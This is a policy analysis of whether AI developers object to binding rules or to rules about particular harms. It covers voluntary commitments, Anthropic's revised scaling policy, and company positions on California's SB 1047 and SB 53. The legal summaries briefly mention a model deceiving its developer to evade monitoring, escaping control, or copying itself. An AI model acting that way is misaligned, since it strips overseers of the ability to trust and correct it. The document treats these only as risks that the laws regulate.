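# Do AI developers object to binding rules, or to rules about particular harms?

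## What are the two explanations, and how can they be told apart?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 they have published safety frameworks, which are plans for testing models for catastrophic risks and adding safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. Catastrophic risks are risks of mass casualties or very large damage, for example from bioweapons, cyberattacks or loss of control of a model. In the same years, developers contested laws about present harms, which are already happening to identifiable people and include injury to minors using chatbots, discrimination and sexual deepfakes.

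Two explanations fit this pattern. According to the harm-type explanation, a developer's position depends on the subject of the rule, so developers accept rules about catastrophic risk, which mostly concern future models, and resist rules about harms that their present products cause. According to the voluntary-versus-binding explanation, it depends on legal force, so developers welcome voluntary commitments and oppose binding obligations, whatever the harm. A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company can change, and no AI-specific law punishes the company for breaking it. A binding obligation is a legal duty backed by penalties, court orders or liability.

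| | Voluntary measure | Binding measure |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Safety frameworks, the Seoul commitments. Both explanations predict support. | California's SB 1047 and SB 53. Harm type predicts support; legal force predicts opposition. |
| Present harm | The 2024 pledges on sexual imagery. Harm type predicts reluctance; legal force predicts support. | Laws on chatbots and minors, discrimination, deepfakes. Both explanations predict opposition. |

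People usually compare voluntary frameworks for catastrophic risk with binding laws on present harm, the top-left and bottom-right cells of the table. These cells differ in both the kind of harm and the legal force, and both explanations predict the same result in each. We therefore can't tell the explanations apart by adding more examples from these two cells.

The other two combinations, binding rules on catastrophic risks and voluntary measures on present harms, can help tell the explanations apart. Most large developers opposed SB 1047 in 2024, which supports the explanation that developers object to binding rules. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, which contradicts the strict form of that explanation. Voluntary measures on present harms are weaker evidence, because signing a promise is easy and a company that dislikes present-harm laws might sign one anyway, perhaps hoping to avoid the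 law. A refusal to sign would be stronger evidence than a signature.

### The voluntary measures

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised, among other things, to have internal and outside testers probe new models for dangers (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) from theft, and mark AI-generated audio and images. The promises applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market.

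The commitments also covered both rows of the table. Red teams were to examine biological and cyber risks and a model's capacity to copy itself, as well as bias and discrimination, and another commitment concerned privacy and the protection of children. Because companies signed the whole package, we can't tell from their signatures which harms they cared about. The White House described the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The companies therefore accepted on paper that law might follow, but this didn't commit them to any particular law.

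Even a voluntary promise has some legal weight. In a 2023 note to clients, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine raised the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, could treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. The rule against deceptive practices is a general one against misleading the public, and a company can avoid breaking it by changing the promise openly.

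Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all 16 had done. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats, and gave a point only where the company itself had published sufficient evidence by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the scores, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77%, Microsoft with 73%, and Amazon and Meta with 67% each. Apple came last with 13%.

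These scores measure disclosure, and a company may do more than it discloses. This problem is worst for the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero and where secrecy can be a precaution. (Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results; the company scores they describe average 17%.) Wang and colleagues also fault the commitments for having no mechanism to monitor whether companies kept them.

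If the harm-type explanation extended to voluntary promises, companies should have kept their promises about catastrophic risk better than the others. The scores don't show this pattern. Weight security, which matters most when a dangerous model could fall into the wrong hands, had the lowest average. Watermarking and other marks of origin, which mainly address deepfakes, had the highest, at 92%, although that figure includes companies that make no audio or images and so passed by default. The average was 84% among the eight companies that do make them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red teams had covered every risk area on the list, and only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams. Vague wording also makes the comparison harder. Meta earned the point for protecting children through partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although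 Wang and colleagues observe that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

A cleaner case of a voluntary measure on a present harm came in September 2024. The White House (2024) announced that Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with the data provider Common Crawl, would source their datasets responsibly and safeguard them from image-based sexual abuse. According to ABC News' *Tech companies commit to fighting harmful AI sexual imagery by curbing nudity*, the developers in the group also promised to remove nude images from training data, but only "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model". This qualifier left each company to judge when the promise applied. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic had made a promise that concerned only a present harm, which a strict harm-type explanation would not predict.

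The Seoul commitments belong almost entirely in the top row. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed them at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks and to set thresholds at which those risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could keep the risk below the threshold. The companies remained free to change their approaches as the science develops, if they explain the changes publicly.

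Developers have kept their voluntary commitments unevenly. Six signatories, including Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu, had still not published a framework when the non-profit model evaluator METR compiled *Frontier AI Safety Policies* (copy from December 2025). Earlier, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report that three of four developers had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute the pre-release access they had agreed to at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit.

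Publishing a safety framework also does little to show which explanation is right. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the frameworks of twelve developers. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would score 54%, three times the median. The paper also finds that vague commitments make it hard to determine whether a company has kept them. A company's support for such a vague commitment is weak evidence of how it would respond to a precise duty on the same subject.

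### A promise the company can rewrite

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest example of a voluntary commitment changing after it was made. The policy, published in September 2023, tied levels of model capability to sets of safeguards. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes its central pledge as a promise to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped that pledge, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

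Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It includes a public roadmap of safety goals that "are not hard commitments". Some promises to delay remain in an appendix, but all of them depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay if it has, or will imminently have, a model able to speed up AI research dramatically and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay to match competitors if all those with such models can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. A later revision, version 3.1 of April 2026, clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

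Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the strictest safeguards in the old policy might be impossible for one company to provide alone. The policy itself adds that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development.

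The policy is voluntary in the sense that Anthropic can change it without a regulator. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in the policy and can revise that definition, but it cannot revise the specific thresholds that define the term in a law such as SB 53. It handles those legal requirements in separate compliance documents.

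The episode only partly supports the voluntary-versus-binding explanation. In the same policy, Anthropic says its industry-wide recommendations would probably be best put into effect by having third parties govern all relevant developers, possibly through national regulation. If a promise puts a company at too great a disadvantage because its competitors have not made it, the company has a reason to want a rule that covers everyone. However, the statement commits Anthropic to little until legislators are considering a bill that would grant such powers.

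### Degrees of bindingness

Some laws constrain developers more than others. A disclosure duty is usually the lightest constraint. The developer must publish its framework or report incidents, and faces a penalty if it fails to do so or makes false statements, but it largely decides the content itself. Under a mandated audit, an outside body checks the developer's claims. Prescribed safeguards leave the company less choice, since a legislature or regulator decides what it must do before it trains or releases a model. The power to halt a model is the strongest constraint, because it lets an authority block a release or order a withdrawal.

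Liability, the legal responsibility to pay for harm after it occurs, does not fit neatly on this ladder. It leaves the precautions to the company but can cost far more than any audit. Under pre-harm enforcement, by contrast, a developer faces penalties or court orders for inadequate safety measures before anyone is harmed.

The wording of a duty matters as well as the penalty. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) places requirements on a spectrum from high-level principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, to specific rules, such as a duty to test for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier for regulators to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and can encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, but they create uncertainty and cost more to enforce. A developer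 that complains that a bill is vague may therefore want either a clearer binding rule or no rule, and the complaint alone does not show which.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, offers a test of how much outside control an arrangement provides. Accountability requires overseers to be able to see what a company does, make it justify itself before a competent body, and impose consequences. A duty only to disclose provides little beyond the first. The US Food and Drug Administration has all three for medical devices, since it can order recalls and withdraw a device's authorisation. Rost rates AI laboratories' voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design among the six arrangements he compares, though his ratings are one analyst's judgement.

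The voluntary-versus-binding explanation can take a graded form, in which developers' opposition grows with the strength of the duty. This version is consistent with a developer endorsing a disclosure law, but it can become too easy to defend, because a supporter of the explanation can call the duty light after any endorsement. A fair test would classify each duty before looking at who supported it, then compare rules of similar strength across the two kinds of harm. Laws that codify what companies already do voluntarily should be noted separately, because they change companies' conduct little even where the penalties are real. Anthropic counts the framework requirements in California, New York and the European Union as a success for voluntary policies like its own.

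### Coding a developer's position

A developer's public position on a measure takes one of four values:

- It endorses the measure if it asks lawmakers to adopt it or, where the measure is voluntary, signs it.
- It conditionally supports the measure if it backs it only with amendments, or judges it acceptable without endorsing it.
- It stays silent if it takes no public position.
- It opposes the measure if it asks lawmakers to reject it or an executive to veto it.

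This report records each position against a particular version of a proposed rule, since amendments can turn an opponent into a conditional supporter. It records reasons separately. A company that opposes a state bill while asking Congress for a national law, perhaps one that would override state laws on the same matter (preemption), still counts as opposing the state bill. Its call for a national law is evidence about what kind of binding rule it would accept, and that evidence is stronger the more detail the company gives about duties and penalties.

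It also matters whether a statement comes from a company or its trade association. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had six members at the end of 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. When the Seoul commitments came out, the forum's director and representatives of five of the companies praised them in separate statements, published in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Nick Clegg of Meta wrote there about his company's open-source model and safety tools without naming the commitments. Members may disagree over a contested bill, and an association's letter can hide this. This report therefore treats such a letter as the association's position, and as a member's only if that member signs or repeats it. If a company stays silent while its trade group opposes a bill, the report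 records both the silence and the opposition.

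## Why did most large developers oppose SB 1047?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic risks. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed an amended version at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reported that the bill would have set a de facto national standard, because there was no federal law on the subject, and that the technology industry lobbied intensely to defeat it. The bill was a binding rule on catastrophic risk, so the two explanations, that developers object to binding rules or that they object to rules about particular harms,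 predict opposite responses to it.

### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied only to "covered models", which were those whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. A company that trained a covered model further (fine-tuning) also took on a developer's duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the number of operations, but only the legislature could change the $100 million threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the computing threshold was roughly ten times what had been used to train any model at the time, so the bill would have covered no product then on the market.

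The duties concerned "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered damage on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable severity. The term excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

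Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse and build a way to shut it down promptly. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves.

The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol, in effect a compulsory safety framework. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test for critical harm, when it would shut a model down and how it could change the protocol. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer chose its own tests and safeguards, but they had to meet a legal duty to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks of critical harm. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and give the state's Attorney General the full one on request.

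Once a model was trained, the bill prohibited its developer from releasing it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, the bill required the developer to hire an independent auditor every year and send the Attorney General a statement of compliance. It also required the developer to report safety incidents, within 72 hours according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. The bill allowed the Attorney General to sue over violations and protected employees from retaliation for reporting dangers. It required operators of large computing clusters to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model.

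The bill combined disclosure, audits, prescribed safeguards and a ban on some releases. Even after its amendments it was a strong binding measure, and we cannot infer from opposition to it how the same companies would have received a disclosure law.

### What the amendments removed

An earlier version of the bill, from June, went further. It would have created a Frontier Model Division, a state body that would issue safety guidance, accredit auditors and review companies' yearly certifications, which executives would have signed under penalty of perjury. Developers would have had to provide "reasonable assurance" that they would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk. The Attorney General could have sought penalties of up to 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones.

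Wiener substantially amended the bill on 15 August in response to industry advice, according to Bustamante's *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (2024). The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty. They also ended the Attorney General's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). The Attorney General could still sue after a catastrophe and could ask a company to stop an operation that looked dangerous. The final text replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". However, it required audits sooner than the June version, which would not have required them until 2028.

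### Who took which side

In June, no large AI developer appeared under its own name on the Assembly committee's list of registered positions on the bill. The listed opponents were trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. BSA, a software industry group, opposed the bill unless it was amended. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

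According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, cautiously supported it.

| Company or group | Position on the amended bill | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Federal government should regulate frontier models; talent might leave California |
| Google, Meta | Opposed | Possible damage to innovation |
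| Microsoft | No recorded position | None |
| Anthropic | Conditional support | Benefits "likely outweigh" costs |
| Elon Musk (xAI) | Cautious support | None recorded |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Opposed | Premature; duplicates federal work; harms open-source AI |

The entries for Google and Meta rest on a one-line press summary, and the general worry about innovation it reports could apply to almost any rule. Musk supported the bill in his own name, although it is reasonable to connect his support with the company he runs. The lack of a recorded statement from Microsoft is weak evidence that it made none. Anthropic's position was easy to misread at the time. Silicon Republic listed the company among the bill's opponents on 22 August, a day after Anthropic's chief executive had told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

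The trade groups gave more detailed reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition, called the requirements vague and in places technically infeasible. It objected that the bill regulated AI technology instead of its high-risk uses and could make developers liable for misuse they had failed to foresee. It also pointed out a real flaw in the exemption for harmless models, which required developers to decide whether a model qualified before training it, when there was nothing to test. The Assembly committee removed the exemption.

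Start-ups had their own complaint about who should be responsible for misuse. In a June letter with more than 100 signatories, the start-up investor Y Combinator argued that responsibility should lie "with those who abuse these tools, not with the developers who create them". *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), from the national business lobby, added that small firms depend on open-source models, whose developers might find compliance impossible.

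The Chamber of Progress argued that the bill would entrench the largest developers, because it treated existing leading models and anything built on them more favourably than new competitors. If that was right, the largest developers had a commercial reason to support the bill. But most of them opposed it, so they either disagreed with this prediction or thought the bill's disadvantages outweighed this benefit.

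### OpenAI's letter and Wiener's reply

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on 21 August, six days after the amendments. OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of developing and deploying frontier systems safely but opposed the bill, mainly because California would be the regulator. Kwon argued that biological, chemical and nuclear risks are matters of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to manage. If states competed with those agencies for the few available specialists, he wrote, oversight would become weaker and more fragmented.

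He also argued that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. He cited a [letter](https://democrats-science.house.gov) from Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in the state.

Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". He was right about the substance of the duties, since Kwon did not object to the size threshold, testing, shutdown, audits or the standard of care. Kwon mentioned the protocols, the Attorney General and the new Board of Frontier Models, but objected only to state bodies having those roles. However, Wiener overstated OpenAI's support when he claimed it had acknowledged the core provisions as "reasonable and implementable". Kwon had supported only "the intent behind some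 of its provisions".

Wiener called the prediction that companies would leave California a "tired argument" (Fortune, 2024), because the bill covered any business offering services to Californians, wherever it had its headquarters. His argument does not address Lofgren's warning that companies might withhold models from California, although they would lose customers in a very large market by doing so.

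Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally regulate AI but doubted that it would, pointing out that Californians would have had no data privacy law if the state had waited for Congress. Kwon's own examples of federal action give some support to this doubt. He cited OpenAI's voluntary commitments and its support for three bills in Congress, which he said would give congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, widen access to research resources and strengthen AI education. None of those aims involves requiring developers to test a model or hold back a dangerous one. Kwon's letter could therefore reflect a sincere preference for binding federal rules or a preference for no binding rules at all.

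Kwon suggested that states develop targeted policies on problems such as bias in hiring and deepfakes, and offered to work with state lawmakers on them. OpenAI therefore opposed a state law on catastrophic risk while expressing openness to state laws on these present harms, the reverse of what the harm-type explanation predicts. The offer did not commit the company to any particular bill, so it is weaker evidence than the opposition.

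Wiener also maintained that the bill added little to what companies had already promised, describing it in his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* as a "light touch" measure that codified the largest companies' voluntary commitments. This is accurate for the central duty, which resembled the commitments that OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI had made in Seoul that May. But those companies had not agreed to legally required annual audits, compulsory reports to the Attorney General or lawsuits. A company could stand by its promise and still object to these additions, though OpenAI's letter did not object to them.

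### Anthropic's case against pre-harm enforcement

Anthropic criticised the bill provision by provision. On 23 July, before the amendments, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as written but would if the legislature made the changes it listed. It accepted the case for regulation and wrote that private companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. It had applied its own Responsible Scaling Policy to two product launches and considered the burden reasonable for any company able to train a covered model.

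Anthropic's main objection was to pre-harm enforcement. Under the July version of the bill, the state could seek large penalties from a developer for an inadequate protocol even if no one had been harmed. Anthropic argued that this suits mature industries with known best practices, whereas AI safety still required original research. Its main evidence was its experience with its own scaling policy. Company leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting the policy, and the first launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic also argued that regulators with no experience of building frontier models might require measures that did not work, and that companies would then work on compliance instead of finding better ones.

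Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Developers would have to publish a protocol, but the state would not decide its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company failed to publish or implement a protocol, if it made materially false statements about the protocol, or if a catastrophic risk was imminent. If a poor protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused the model.

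Anthropic justified that liability by contrasting AI with laptops. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts do not blame the manufacturer, which could not realistically have prevented it. But an AI developer can train a model to refuse destructive requests, so Anthropic argued that developers should have a duty to investigate foreseeable misuse and take reasonable steps against it. This was a substantial concession from a developer, and it contradicted Y Combinator's view that only the abuser should be responsible.

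Deterrence has a serious weakness for harms of this size, because a company can lose no more than it owns. A developer worth $5 billion could pay for the damage from a $1 billion cyberattack, but the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent a $400 billion disaster than a $5 billion one. Payment also cannot reverse mass deaths. Regulators use pre-harm enforcement for such cases, where waiting for an accident would be unacceptable. Anthropic's point about immature standards is a reason to write pre-harm rules cautiously, but it does not show that liability alone would be enough.

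### What Anthropic got, and its August letter

The August amendments met some of Anthropic's requests and left others out:

| Anthropic's request in July | Amended bill |
|---|---|
| Narrow enforcement before harm | Largely met, but the Attorney General could still seek court orders |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Met, with some of its powers moving to another state agency |
| Make the quality of a protocol count towards liability | Met |
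| Remove the perjury penalty | Met |
| Treat fine-tuning as a new model only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly met, with a $10 million threshold |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Not met |
| Drop customer checks by cloud providers | Not met |
| Narrow whistleblower protections | Not met |
| Remove the open-ended category of critical harm | Not met |

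On 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal (Anthropic, 2024). He wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain of this. He did not ask Newsom to sign it, so the letter counts as conditional support.

Amodei thought the bill's main benefit was that it would require companies to have safety protocols and be honest about them. Some companies had still not adopted a protocol, others had been vague, and nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its tests. He also liked that the bill tied liability to the quality of a company's protocol, which would give companies a reason to make their protocols effective. He thought companies like Anthropic could manage the compliance burden.

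His remaining concerns were mostly about enforcement before any harm had occurred. A state agency could issue binding requirements for auditors, and the auditors would check compliance with the whole bill, including its broad duty of reasonable care. If implemented poorly, this could bring back the prescriptive oversight that the amendments had removed. The Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm could have the same effect.

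Amodei agreed with OpenAI that the federal government might in theory be the best regulator of national security risks, but he drew a different conclusion because he doubted that Congress would act in time. He expected serious misuse to become possible in as little as one to three years. He also argued for delaying detailed rules, which he thought might become appropriate in two to three years, so by his own estimates dangerous capabilities could arrive before the rules meant to control them.

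### Legal force, design, cost or state authority

The opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta suggests that the type of harm SB 1047 covered does not fully explain developers' objections. All three had made voluntary promises about catastrophic risk, yet they opposed a law that would have made the core of those promises compulsory. Fortune (2024) noted in July that some of the companies and leaders resisting the bill had previously called for regulation.

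It is less clear that developers opposed the bill because it was legally binding. The amendments are a partial test of whether they objected to its design instead. Removing the new agency and lawsuits before harm should have won over developers that objected mainly to those. Anthropic did change its position. OpenAI stated its opposition after the amendments and named no remaining duty that it wanted to change. But the amendments kept audits, court orders and the ban on risky releases, so a developer that disliked those had no reason to change sides.

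Cost is a weaker explanation for the largest companies' opposition, because Anthropic considered the burden manageable with far fewer resources than Google or Meta. Meta had a more specific reason for concern because it releases the weights of its models, and the bill required developers to assess what could happen when other people modified a model. The bill's ban on risky releases also covered modified copies. Meta could therefore have objected to this bill while accepting a binding rule that treated open models differently.

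OpenAI said it opposed SB 1047 because AI safety should be regulated by the federal government rather than by states, but its letter alone is not enough to establish whether that was its real reason. Its response to a federal bill with similar duties would be better evidence.

Anthropic's position contradicts the claim that developers reject every binding rule. Anthropic accepted compulsory protocols, penalties for false statements and wider liability. It resisted letting the state judge a company's safeguards before any harm had occurred, which was the part of the bill that gave the state the most control. This fits the graded version of the voluntary-versus-binding explanation, in which developers object more to a rule the more control it gives the state.

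### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16 according to Bustamante, or 49 to 15 according to Wiener's press release, and the Senate then approved the amended text. Newsom (2024) vetoed it a month later. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power instead of the risks they posed. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". The bill would indeed have generally excluded models that cost less than $100 million to train. He also objected that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large one. The California Chamber of Commerce had made a similar complaint.

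Newsom did not adopt OpenAI's central argument. He wrote that California does have a role in regulating AI's national security implications, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He noted that he had signed over a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days.

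After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom convened an expert group on frontier models, whose recommendations led to SB 53, a narrower bill that relied on transparency, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

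## Why did Anthropic endorse SB 53, and where did the others stand?

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, followed SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly one year after the veto. Like SB 1047, it is a binding rule on catastrophic risk, but it works mainly through disclosure. Anthropic endorsed it before the legislature's final vote, which makes it the strongest counterexample from 2025 to the view that developers oppose all binding rules.

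### The expert report

In September 2024 Newsom asked three experts to advise the state on governing generative AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group released a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in March 2025 and the final text on 17 June. The report took no side on any particular bill, but set out eight principles and described the overall approach as "trust but verify".

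Under this approach, lawmakers draw on what companies know about their own models but give outsiders ways to check the companies' claims. The group's main tools were published information, whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation and a system for reporting incidents. It found that the industry had no settled norms for transparency and disclosed little in several important areas, including how companies test models before release.

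Bommasani and colleagues counted modelling, simulations and the history of other industries as evidence, alongside harms already observed. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because he wanted rules grounded in empirical analysis, and a critic could have taken that to mean waiting until AI had done serious damage. One of the group's historical cases was the tobacco industry, which concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. AI developers also know more than anyone else about the risks of their products, so the group wanted that knowledge to reach policymakers and independent experts.

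### How the bill narrowed

Senator Wiener used the group's recommendations to rework SB 53, but the bill lost several of its stronger provisions over the summer. The September edition of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes and attributes them to "opposition concerns". In July the committee had added yearly third-party audits, delayed until 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators later removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million.

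Another change reduced what the public would learn. The July version required developers to publish their assessments of risks from models they used internally, while the final version has them send summaries to the state in confidence. The final version also no longer protects contractors who report dangers, so an outside tester of a model has less protection than an employee. The July version would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The final version leaves that to the legislature, with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology.

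Dropping the audits weakened the "verify" half of the experts' formula, because a developer must still describe its approach to using outside evaluators but doesn't have to hire any. The Senate approved the final text 29–8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It had passed an earlier version 37–0.

### What the enacted law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level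 help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain the developer's approach to ten topics, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

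Every covered developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. Developers can include all this in the system card, the technical document that many already publish with a model. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

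Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law defines incidents narrowly. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even without injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk.

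The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

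The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. It applies to large developers that fail to publish or send a required document, fail to report an incident, make a materially false statement or break their own framework. The state can act before anyone is harmed, but it enforces the developer's own framework and doesn't judge whether that framework is adequate.

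| Provision | SB 1047 (final text, vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (enacted 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Training above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Training above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Safety plan | Required before training; redacted copy published | Published, with redactions allowed; developer must follow it |
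| Standard of care | Reasonable care against critical harm | None |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Dangerous models | Release prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | No prohibition; risk summaries published at release |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation | Protection for safety staff; anonymous channel at large developers |
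| Checks on cloud customers | Required of large computing clusters | None |
| State body | Board of Frontier Models | No new regulator |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Court orders over safety | Available to the Attorney General | None; courts can intervene over retaliation |

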